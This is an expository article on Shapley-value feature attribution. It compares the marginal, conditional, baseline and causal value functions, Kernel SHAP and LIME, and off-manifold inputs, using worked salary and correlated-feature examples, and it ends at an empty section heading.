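# Independence and off-manifold assumptions in Shapley-value feature attribution

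## What is a feature's Shapley value, and where does it rest on an assumption about the data?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, the amount by which that feature raised or lowered the prediction. One of the leading approaches uses the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation among the members of a group. SHAP, the best-known software for this purpose, grew out of a 2017 paper. LIME, a method from 2016, produces similar numbers by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one case.

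Shapley's rule requires knowing what every subset of the group could have earned without the rest. For a model, this means knowing what it would output if only some of the features were known. The model doesn't provide these outputs, so whoever computes the Shapley values has to fill in the missing features, and every way of doing so assumes something about how the features are related in the data.

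Take a model that predicts salaries from age, years of experience and whether the person has a degree. In thousands of dollars, its prediction is

$$f = 30 + e + 10d + 0.5\,e\,d$$

where $e$ is the years of experience and $d$ is 1 for people with a degree and 0 for the rest. Age is one of the inputs but has no effect on the output. The employer's data contain four kinds of employee in equal numbers: 25-year-olds with 2 years of experience and 55-year-olds with 30 years, each with and without a degree. The predictions for the younger pair are 32 without a degree and 43 with one. For the older pair they are 60 and 85. The average of all four is 55.

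For the 55-year-old with 30 years of experience and a degree, the model predicts 85, which is 30 above the average. An attribution has to divide that 30 among the three features. This is difficult because the last term of the model makes the effect of a degree depend on experience. A degree adds 11 to the salary of someone with 2 years of experience and 25 to the salary of someone with 30.

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) considers every subset of the features, including the empty one, because hiding one feature at a time can give no credit to the features that produce a result. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result certain to be true, so each value scores zero. When both are hidden, the chance of "true" falls to 3/4, and the 1/4 difference is split equally, giving each value 1/8.

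### The formula

In game theory the members of the group are players, and any subset of them is a coalition. A function $v(S)$ gives the worth of each coalition $S$, for instance the profit a company would make if only the employees in $S$ came to work. In feature attribution the features are the players, a coalition is the set of features treated as known, and $v$, the value function, gives the model's output for each coalition. With $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

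$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracketed term is the change in $v$ when $j$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front of it is the share of the $M!$ possible joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in $v$ when $j$ joins, taken over every order in which the features can join one at a time. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two possible coalitions of one, and 1/3 for joining the coalition of the other two.

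Suppose we are given these values for the salary model: 55 when nothing is known, 72.5 when experience is known, 64 when the degree is known and 85 when both are. Knowing age as well changes none of them. The three features can join in six orders. Experience comes before the degree in three of them and adds 72.5 − 55 = 17.5. In the other three it comes after the degree and adds 85 − 64 = 21, so its average contribution is 19.25. The degree adds 9 when it comes before experience and 12.5 when it comes after, which averages to 10.75. Age adds nothing in any order. The prediction of 85 is therefore the average prediction of 55, plus 19.25 for experience and 10.75 for the degree.

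The formula is appealing because it is the only rule with all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the difference between $v$ of the full set and $v$ of the empty set, here 30. Symmetry means that two features receive the same amount if they make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$. Linearity means that when two games are added, their attributions add too, so the explanation of an average of two models is the average of their explanations. Linearity is perhaps the least obvious requirement, and Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, find that it makes little intuitive sense for measuring influence. They instead use a characterisation based on efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, which means that a feature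 that contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another should not score lower in the first.

These properties constrain the attributions for a given $v$, but they do not determine which $v$ to use and are not directly about the model $f$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) mainly object to the usual appeal to uniqueness because the Shapley value is unique only for a given value function, and a model has many possible value functions. They therefore restate the dummy axiom in terms of the model, requiring that a feature the model never uses receive zero attribution. This stronger requirement is the dummy property, which some authors call sensitivity. In the salary example, age satisfies both versions, but only because of the particular values of $v$ supplied above.

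### Filling in the absent features

Machine learning models "are not coalitional games by default" (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*). The salary formula, for example, has no output if experience, $e$, is unknown. Most neural networks and many other models also have no output when an input is missing.

One could train a separate model for every subset of features and use its predictions as $v$, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in earlier work. But twenty features would require 1,048,576 models, and the result would describe all of them together, when the usual aim is to explain the one in use. The alternative is to keep that model and fill in values for the absent features. Below, $x$ is the case to be explained, $x_S$ its known values, $\bar S$ the set of absent features and $X$ a random row of the data. Most of the literature uses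 one of three definitions of $v$.

The baseline value function takes the absent values from one fixed reference input $b$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

The marginal value function draws them from the data without regard to the known values, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional value function averages only over cases that agree with the known values:

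$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

For the 55-year-old graduate with 30 years of experience, and with the 25-year-old without a degree as the reference input, the three give:

| Known features | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 55 | 55 |
| age | 32 | 55 | 72.5 |
| experience | 60 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| degree | 43 | 64 | 64 |
| age, experience | 60 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
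| age, degree | 43 | 64 | 85 |
| experience, degree | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| all three | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The marginal column contains the values used in the hand calculation. It differs from the conditional column only in the two rows where age is known and experience is not. In this company a 55-year-old always has 30 years of experience, so knowing the age also determines the experience, and the conditional value changes. The marginal value stays the same because experience is drawn independently of age and age has no effect of its own.

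The baseline column instead shows why the graduate earns more than one particular colleague. The total to divide is 85 − 32 = 53, of which experience receives 35 and the degree 18. These attributions can depend heavily on the choice of colleague, or of an artificial reference such as a row of zeros. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example in which a model has a gender feature and the baseline is all zeros. Being male receives an attribution of 0 if the analyst codes male as 0, but −10 if the analyst codes male as 1 and rewrites the model so that the man's prediction stays the same.

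A marginal attribution is the average of the baseline attributions computed with each row of the data as the reference. In the salary example, experience receives 35 when the reference is the young employee without a degree, 42 when it is the young employee with one, and 0 when it is either of the two older employees, whose experience is the same as the graduate's. The mean is again 19.25. Because each reference is a complete row, the absent features keep their relations with one another, and the marginal value function drops only the dependence between the absent features and the known ones. Some methods draw every absent feature separately, which assumes that all of them are independent.

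For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, the marginal attributions have a simple closed form. Adding feature $j$ to any coalition replaces the feature's average with its actual value and changes nothing else. This changes the expected prediction by $\beta_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ for every coalition, so that is also the Shapley value.

### The independence step of 2017

The paper behind the SHAP software contains two of these value functions, one in the definition and one in the computation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation. They then list a chain of simplifications for computing it. In the notation above, and with the sampling written out as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, later wrote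 it, the chain is

$$\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,dx_{\bar S} \\
&\approx \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S} \\
&\approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition. The second line replaces $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$ with $p(x_{\bar S})$, a step Lundberg and Lee label "assume feature independence". This turns the conditional value function into the marginal one. The third line replaces the integral with an average over $K$ rows $x^{(k)}$ of background data, the sample from which a SHAP tool takes the values of absent features.

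The second approximation sign reflects ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as $K$ grows, but the first reflects the error from assuming independence, which does not. In the salary example, $v(\{\text{age}\})$ would still be 55 with a million background rows, while the conditional expectation is 72.5.

The step is exact if the absent features are independent of the known ones for every coalition. Since the coalitions run through all subsets, this amounts to mutual independence of the features, which Aas and colleagues remark is very rare in observational data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the marginal and conditional value functions agree only under mutual independence. This condition is necessary for agreement across all models, but not for every particular model. Suppose the salary model were just $30 + 10d$. The degree is independent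 of age and experience in the employer's data, so the two value functions would agree for every coalition, even though age and experience determine each other completely.

Lundberg and Lee cite earlier methods that make the same assumption. Štrumbelj and Kononenko combined known values with values drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Datta and colleagues deliberately drew the replaced inputs from their joint distribution, independently of the inputs they kept. Their example is a moving company that screens applicants by gender and by ability to lift weights, which are correlated. If giving women random values for gender leaves the share of women hired unchanged, but giving them random values for lifting ability raises it, the analyst learns that the system uses lifting ability and not gender. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019)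 likewise argue that independent draws, which Lundberg and Lee treat as an approximation, give the right quantity, and that the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition is the wrong one. Aas and colleagues instead set out to compute the conditional expectation more accurately.

### How Kernel SHAP and LIME query a model

Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's algorithm for estimating Shapley values for any model (Tree SHAP, for tree ensembles, is a separate algorithm). It has two parts. To get $v(S)$ for one coalition, it copies the known values of the case into each background row, runs the model on the resulting inputs and averages the outputs, exactly as in the last line of the chain above. To avoid doing this for all $2^M$ coalitions, it draws a sample of them and fits a weighted linear regression of $v(S)$ on indicators of which features are in $S$. With the weights

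$$k(M,S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)},$$

the coefficients of the full regression are the Shapley values. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five, so most coalitions matter little and a sample can do well. The default in the SHAP documentation is $2M + 2048$ evaluations per prediction, or 2,088 for twenty features. The documentation suggests the whole training set as background data for small problems, and a single reference value or a clustered summary for larger ones. A user who takes the single reference value has moved from the marginal to the baseline value function, perhaps without noticing.

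LIME also switches features on and off and fits a linear model to the results. In the original version, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), it keeps or deletes the words of a text, and keeps or greys out patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME runs the model on many of these altered inputs and gives each a weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The linear model uses a limited number of features, and its coefficients are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee proved that the same regression yields Shapley values if one drops the limit on features and uses the weights $k(M,S)$. With LIME's own weights it generally does not, and the coefficients need not satisfy the four properties. Aas and colleagues add that Shapley values explain how far a prediction is from the average over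 everyone, while LIME explains how far it is from an average over similar cases.

For tabular data, LIME makes a stronger independence assumption than Kernel SHAP. According to the LIME package's documentation, the software perturbs each feature separately. It draws numerical features from a normal distribution with the feature's training mean and standard deviation, and categorical features according to their training frequencies. By default, the normal distribution is centred on the mean of the data rather than on the case being explained, and the weights make the explanation local. In the salary data, age has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, and experience has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 14. A draw one standard deviation below the mean for age and one above the mean for experience produces a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience.

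### Inputs off the data manifold

Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of conceivable inputs. Researchers call that part the data manifold, often meaning nothing more precise than "where the data are". A spliced input combines the known features' values from one case with the absent features' values from another. It may lie off the manifold, for example by pairing an age of 25 with 30 years of work experience. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, relay the complaint that the marginal value function leads to evaluations on "impossible data points".

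In the salary example, computing the marginal value for known experience means copying 30 years into all four background rows, so two of the four inputs describe the impossible 25-year-old with 30 years of experience. This does no harm here because age has no effect on the output. If the model did use age, half of the average would come from a region with no training examples. This could not happen if the features were independent, because any values that occur separately could also occur together. The conditional value function avoids such inputs by construction, but only if the conditional distribution is known, which Aas and colleagues note is seldom the case.

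### Two meanings of "interventional"

Many papers and software manuals call the marginal value function "interventional", and Chen, Janizek and colleagues write it as $\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(S)]$. The $do$ comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, where it marks setting a variable as opposed to observing it. The notation is ambiguous here because one could set either the model's input or the real-world quantity that the input represents.

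Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program, and they apply the intervention to the numbers. Typing 55 into the age field doesn't change the number in the experience field, so the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, and the interventional expectation equals the marginal one. This requires no knowledge of how age and experience are related in the world.

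*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) treats setting a feature as an intervention in the world, where making a person thirty years older would normally change their experience too. Its value function is $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where the absent features respond according to a causal graph that the analyst has to supply. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, in a world where the season affects the temperature. The marginal attribution for season is zero, but the causal attribution generally is not, because setting the season shifts the temperature. Causal attributions also differ from conditional ones. If the prediction depends only on the season, temperature gets no causal attribution, because setting it doesn't change the season, but it does get a conditional attribution, because observing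 it gives information about the season.

Heskes and colleagues call their version "causal" to distinguish it from the marginal version, and Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "marginal" to "interventional" for the same reason. These names are safer: "marginal" means that the absent values come from the data regardless of the known ones, and "causal" means that they respond to the known ones through a graph of the real-world features. Sarpong and Commey still head their definition "Marginal (interventional) value", and "interventional" in a SHAP manual almost always means marginal. The conditional value function is also called "observational" or "on-manifold".

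## How much does the choice matter when features are correlated?

For the 55-year-old graduate in the salary example, the marginal and conditional value functions differ on only two of the eight coalitions, but every attribution changes. The marginal values are 19.25 for experience, 10.75 for the degree and 0 for age. The conditional values are 9.33 for experience, 11.33 for the degree and 9.33 for age. Age and experience carry the same information in this company, so whichever joins first gets the credit for both, and averaged over all orders their shares are equal. The degree's attribution rises slightly, even though the degree is independent of both. The degree adds only 9 when it joins before any feature that reveals experience, and this happens in a third of the orders instead of half because age now reveals experience too.

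### A feature the model does not use

Janzing and colleagues reduce the problem to the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ with two binary features that are always equal. Half of the cases are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The average prediction is 1/2 and the model outputs 1 for the case (1,1), so the two features' attributions for that case must sum to 1/2.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
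| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal value function draws $x_1$ from the data regardless of $x_2$, so the expected output stays at 1/2. The conditional one uses the fact that $x_1$ must also be 1. Two features can join in two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes in $v$. The marginal values are

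$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-\tfrac12)\right]=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left[(\tfrac12-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\right]=0,$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\right]=\tfrac14,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\right]=\tfrac14.$$

The conditional values give half of the credit to a feature that does not appear in the formula for $f$. They would also be 1/4 and 1/4 if the model were $x_2$, or the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, because all three models give the same output on every case that occurs. The marginal values differ between the models. They are 1/2 and 0 for $f$, 0 and 1/2 for $x_2$, and 1/4 each for the average.

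### A linear model with two correlated features

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, so this example lets their correlation $r$ vary. The model is linear, $f(x)=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, and its features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is therefore 0. The expected value of $X_2$ given $X_1=x_1$ is $rx_1$, and the expected value of $X_1$ given $X_2=x_2$ is $rx_2$.

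Both value functions have $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$. The marginal attribution follows from the closed form for linear models, with both means equal to 0:

$$\phi_1^{\text{marg}}=\beta_1x_1.$$

The conditional value function replaces the absent feature with its prediction from the known one:

$$v(\{1\})=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2rx_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=\beta_2x_2+\beta_1rx_2.$$

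When feature 1 joins first, it adds $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2rx_1$. When it joins second, it adds $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})=\beta_1x_1-\beta_1rx_2$, since the first feature to join has already taken credit for what it revealed about $x_1$. The average is

$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}}=\beta_1x_1+\frac r2\left(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\right).$$

The formula for feature 2 is the same with the indices swapped. Its correction term is the negative of the one for feature 1, so correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total.

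If the model ignores the second feature, with $\beta_1=1$, $\beta_2=0$ and $r=0.9$, the marginal values at $x=(1,1)$ are 1 and 0, and the conditional values are 0.55 and 0.45. As $r$ approaches 1, the conditional values approach an equal split, as in the binary example.

Heskes and colleagues derive a slightly more general form of the conditional formula and divide each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from replacing a feature's random value with its actual one while the other absent features keep their distribution. The indirect effect comes from the resulting change in that distribution. In this example, the 0.55 is entirely direct and the 0.45 is entirely indirect. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

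The conditional value function can dilute a feature's credit, as in the 0.55 to 0.45 split, and it can also reverse the sign. For the case $x=(0.4,1)$, the same model predicts 0.4, which is above average solely because $x_1$ is above average. The marginal values are 0.4 and 0, but the conditional values are −0.05 and 0.45. The conditional value of $x_1$ is negative because the expected prediction given $x_2=1$ is 0.9, and learning $x_1$ lowers it to 0.4. With these coefficients and $r=0.9$, the two methods give $x_1$ opposite signs in about one case in ten.

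Correlation alone does not guarantee a difference. If $\beta_1=\beta_2$ and $x_1=x_2$, the correction is zero for any $r$, because the two features already have equal shares. The size of the discrepancy also depends on the model and the case being explained, so an analyst can't determine it from a correlation matrix alone.

With more features, the conditional formula becomes harder to read. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, prove that each feature's conditional attribution in a linear model with Gaussian features is a weighted sum of all the features' deviations from their means, with weights that depend on the covariance matrix. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, for example, explain the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the point (1,1,1). If the features are independent, both value functions give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If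 the last two have a correlation of 0.9 and the first is independent of both, the marginal attributions stay the same, but the formula above gives conditional attributions of 1, 2.45 and 2.55. The last two conditional attributions are almost equal, even though the model's coefficients for those features are 2 and 3.

### Why the dummy axiom does not protect an unused feature

The dummy axiom, which every Shapley value satisfies, allows credit for an unused feature. Janzing and colleagues point out that the axiom is about $v$, not $f$. In the conditional column of the binary example, $x_2$ raises $v$ from 1/2 to 1 when it joins the empty coalition, so it is not a dummy in that game and the axiom does not apply to it. In the marginal column, $x_2$ never changes $v$, so the axiom gives it zero credit. All of Shapley's axioms hold in both games, but the conditional attributions violate the dummy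 property that Sundararajan and Najmi state for the model itself.

The marginal value function satisfies this property for every model and every data distribution. Adding feature $j$ to $S$ replaces its random value with its actual value in every model input and leaves the distribution of the other absent features unchanged. If $f$ doesn't use feature $j$, no output changes, so $v(S\cup\{j\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ and the feature's Shapley value is zero. This argument fails for the conditional value function because conditioning on $x_j$ also changes the distribution of the other absent features, including those that $f$ does use.

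An attribution of zero means different things under the marginal and conditional definitions. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of $v$. Its example is a feature that adds no predictive information once the others are known but still receives credit because it adds information to smaller coalitions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) says the conditional value reflects the information a feature carries rather than the model's algebraic dependence on it. Under the marginal definition, a feature the model doesn't use always gets zero, but a feature it does use can also get zero, for example when a linear model's input equals its mean.

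Conditional attributions can also credit features that a fitted model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, and the fitting method kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The other seven features still received nonzero conditional attributions. Correlation may not be the only reason. Their basic method estimates the conditional expectation from patients who match on the known features, and if no other patient shares any of a patient's values, it gives all ten features the same credit.

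Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect with a Gaussian model of the features, which doesn't need exact matches. Using a US health survey of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They explained the model twice with conditional values, once with these four features and once with body mass index added. Body mass index received credit even though the model has no input for it, and the relative importance of the other features fell. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which columns the analyst lists, including columns the model never receives. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ gets the full 1 if it is the only feature listed and 0.55 if $x_2$ is listed as well.

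### Two accuracy experiments

Experiments by Aas and colleagues and by Janzing and colleagues gave opposite results on which of the two value functions is more accurate.

Aas and colleagues simulated data from known distributions so they could calculate the exact conditional Shapley values. In their simplest setting, three Gaussian features have the same pairwise correlation $\rho$, and the response is $x_1+x_2+x_3$ plus a little noise. For each setting, they drew 2,000 training cases, fit a linear regression and explained 100 new predictions, repeating this process ten times. They compared Kernel SHAP with several ways of estimating the conditional distribution and scored each method by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its attributions and the exact conditional ones. Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every other method had a lower error once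 $\rho$ exceeded 0.05.

That threshold is a poor guide to the size of the error. In this model, the marginal and conditional values differ by 0.05 on average at $\rho=0.05$, while a typical marginal attribution is about 0.8 in absolute value. Kernel SHAP comes last at that correlation because the other methods' errors are even smaller. At $\rho=0.5$ the average gap is 0.31, which is no longer negligible. At $\rho=0.98$ it falls to 0.11, because the three coefficients are equal and the three features are nearly identical. If the model had an unused feature, as in the example above, the gap would keep growing with the correlation.

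Other settings in the study used skewed or two-peaked feature distributions, and tree ensembles fitted to a response that changes in steps. The conditional estimators generally remained more accurate. In the hardest setting, a tree ensemble with ten skewed and heavy-tailed features, the mean absolute error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for Tree SHAP and 0.199 for the best conditional estimator.

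In the ten-feature simulations, Aas and colleagues accept the exact conditional values as correct, although these values give credit to the tenth feature, which has no direct influence on the response. In the linear Gaussian version, if this feature is added first and has a value of 1, the expected prediction rises by about $9\rho$, or 4.5 at a correlation of 0.5. Yet in an appendix, they write that giving a nonzero value to a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd".

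Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, where the prediction minus its average is $\sum_j\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$. They took each term of this sum as the true attribution of its feature. In each of 1,000 runs with three Gaussian features, they set one coefficient to zero and drew the other coefficients, the covariance matrix and the case at random. A second set of runs had ten features and three zero coefficients. They computed marginal values with the SHAP package and conditional values with shapr, the package that Aas and colleagues wrote for their own method. The marginal values were closer to the attributions they had taken as true, and most of the very precise results came from the features with zero coefficients.

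The comparison was repeated on 10,299 rows of smartphone sensor data, recorded while people did different activities. Each of 1,000 runs picked four of the 561 features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted the fourth from the other three. The model's accuracy did not matter because the comparison required only known coefficients. The marginal values again had smaller errors.

However, $\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, whatever the correlations. The marginal method could miss this target only through sampling error, while a perfect conditional estimator would miss it whenever correlation moved any credit. Aas and colleagues' experiment has the same problem in reverse. The example with $f=x_1$, $r=0.9$ and $x=(1,1)$ makes this easy to see if both methods do their job perfectly:

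| Method | Attributions | Error against Janzing and colleagues' truth | Error against Aas and colleagues' truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact marginal | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| exact conditional | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Aas and colleagues show that Kernel SHAP is a poor estimator of the conditional values that Lundberg and Lee had defined, and that better estimators exist. Janzing and colleagues show how far an estimate of the conditional values can differ from a linear model's own terms. Neither set of experiments can show which quantity an explanation should report, because each measures error against a quantity chosen in advance. Janzing and colleagues defend their choice with a separate causal argument.

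Most real models have no agreed correct attributions to score against, but researchers can still measure how far the methods disagree. Aas and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP with the kind of conditional estimator that had done best in their simulations, using a tree ensemble that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. In an earlier version of the paper, the two methods agreed closely on two features that were almost independent of the rest, but gave very different values for two that were strongly dependent on others. In that version, they also sorted the features into twelve groups and added up the attributions within each group. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk of default the most according to the conditional estimate and lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

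## Should absent features be drawn independently or conditionally?

Even if both estimates were perfect, the bank customer would still have two contradictory explanations, because the marginal and conditional value functions define different quantities. Both functions have defenders, but other researchers prefer a fixed baseline or a causal graph, and some doubt that any version gives a good general measure of importance.

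### Setting a program's inputs

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal value function by distinguishing a person's true features from the inputs, which are the numbers entered into the program. In their causal graph, an arrow runs from each true feature to its input and from each input to the output $Y=f(X)$. The true features can depend on one another in any way, but no arrow runs from an input back to a true feature.

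Suppose an operator sets the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$, whatever the person's true features are. This cuts the arrows into those inputs. The other inputs still copy the person's true features and keep their usual joint distribution. Averaging the output over people gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal value function. If the operator had instead looked up people whose features already equal $x_S$, their other features would follow $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$ and the average would be the conditional value function.

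This derivation does not require a person's features to be independent. Lundberg and Lee needed that assumption only because they used the marginal value to approximate the conditional one.

The derivation is sound, so opponents have to object to the question it answers, as Heskes and colleagues do. They refuse to separate the model's inputs from the features in the world, because marginal values include only direct effects and so ignore root causes, such as genetic markers, that affect the prediction through other features. People usually give such causes considerable credit when explaining an event. The marginal value function also needs the model's outputs on spliced inputs that may never occur, and the derivation gives no reason to trust those outputs.

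Sundararajan and Najmi raise a different objection, that both value functions can violate symmetry. Their example is the model $x_1+x_2$ with two independent features that are each 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. For the case (2,2), the attributions are $1-p$ and $1-q$, so with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$ the features get 0.1 and 0.9, although they have the same value and the model is symmetric in them. Janzing and colleagues reply that it makes sense for the value farther from its mean to contribute more to the prediction's deviation from its mean. That seems right, since these attributions divide up that deviation.

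### A fixed baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi propose the baseline value function. They argue that Shapley's uniqueness theorem is meaningless for models because many value functions are possible, so they give a new theorem whose conditions refer to the model $f$ itself. It requires symmetry, linearity, efficiency and the dummy property. It also requires that attributions not depend on units, so a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Finally, demand monotonicity requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Given some further technical conditions, baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that meet all these requirements.

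Conditional values can violate demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is the model $100x+y$ with three equally likely cases, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). The formula gives $y$ about 16.1 in the case (1,0) and about −7.9 in (1,1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 therefore raises the prediction from 100 to 101 but lowers the attribution of $y$ by 24. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, which accounts for almost all of the prediction, while $y=1$ leaves $x$ uncertain. A reader who saw only the attributions might conclude that higher values of $y$ lower the prediction.

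The new theorem's result depends on which properties are required. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only method left is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the point (5,1), baseline Shapley values split the total of 216 into 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients splits it into 180 and 36. Both sets of properties sound reasonable, so the theorem alone isn't enough to choose between the methods.

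In practice, the analyst can usefully fit the baseline to the person who needs the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone refused a loan may want to hear only about things they can change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features such as a high-school diploma. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and Sundararajan and Najmi accept that there is sometimes no compelling choice. In that case, they fall back on drawing baselines at random from a distribution. If that is the distribution of the data, the result is the marginal value function again.

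They also prove that for any case and any baseline, some feature distribution makes the conditional attributions arbitrarily close to the baseline ones. In one such distribution, the features are independent and each nearly always takes its baseline value. An analyst who chooses a baseline is therefore replacing the actual distribution of the data with an extreme one.

### What conditional values measure

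Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, object that marginal values, unlike conditional ones, can differ between models that give the same output for every case that occurs. If the salary model calculated experience from age, every employee's prediction would stay the same, but the graduate's marginal attribution of 19.25 would move from experience to age. If gender can be calculated from the other features, the same kind of rewriting removes it from the formula, and so reduces its marginal attribution to zero, without changing any decision.

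Their positive argument concerns accurate models. Let $f_y(x)$ be the predicted probability that case $x$ belongs to class $y$, and suppose the model is perfect, so that this equals the true probability $p(y\mid x)$. The conditional value function then becomes

$$v(S)=\int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=p(y\mid x_S).$$

The integral averages the probability of $y$ over the possible values of the absent features, given the known ones. By the law of total probability, the result is the probability of $y$ given the known features alone. So $v(S)$ no longer depends on the model and is the best possible prediction of $y$ from the features in $S$. A feature gets credit for improving that prediction. The marginal version replaces $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$ with $p(x_{\bar S})$, and its integral can't be interpreted this way unless the features are independent.

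Frye and colleagues checked this result on data about drug use. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a person had taken ecstasy or mushrooms. These features have so few possible combinations that they could sample the conditional distributions directly from the data. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values with each forest's accuracy as $v(S)$. Accuracy here is the chance that a label drawn from the forest's predicted probabilities is correct. The resulting Shapley values measure the average gain in accuracy from adding a feature to the training data. They agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions averaged over the data.

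This is good evidence that conditional values measure how well features predict the outcome, at least when the model is accurate and the conditional distribution is easy to estimate. The comparison used averages over the whole dataset, so it is weaker evidence about single predictions. Retraining is also a less reliable benchmark for some other models. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) show in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that it can give incorrect Shapley values when a model is linear in some variables and more flexible in others, so they keep the original model and average over the absent features conditionally.

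A defender of marginal values can also use the limit result. If every perfect model gets the same conditional explanation, that explanation can't show which features a particular model uses. If a bank replaced experience with age in its formula, the conditional attributions would not reveal the change. Real models are also imperfect, so $v(S)$ combines the model's errors with relationships in the data, and the attributions alone don't show which of the two a given number reflects.

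### True to the model or true to the data

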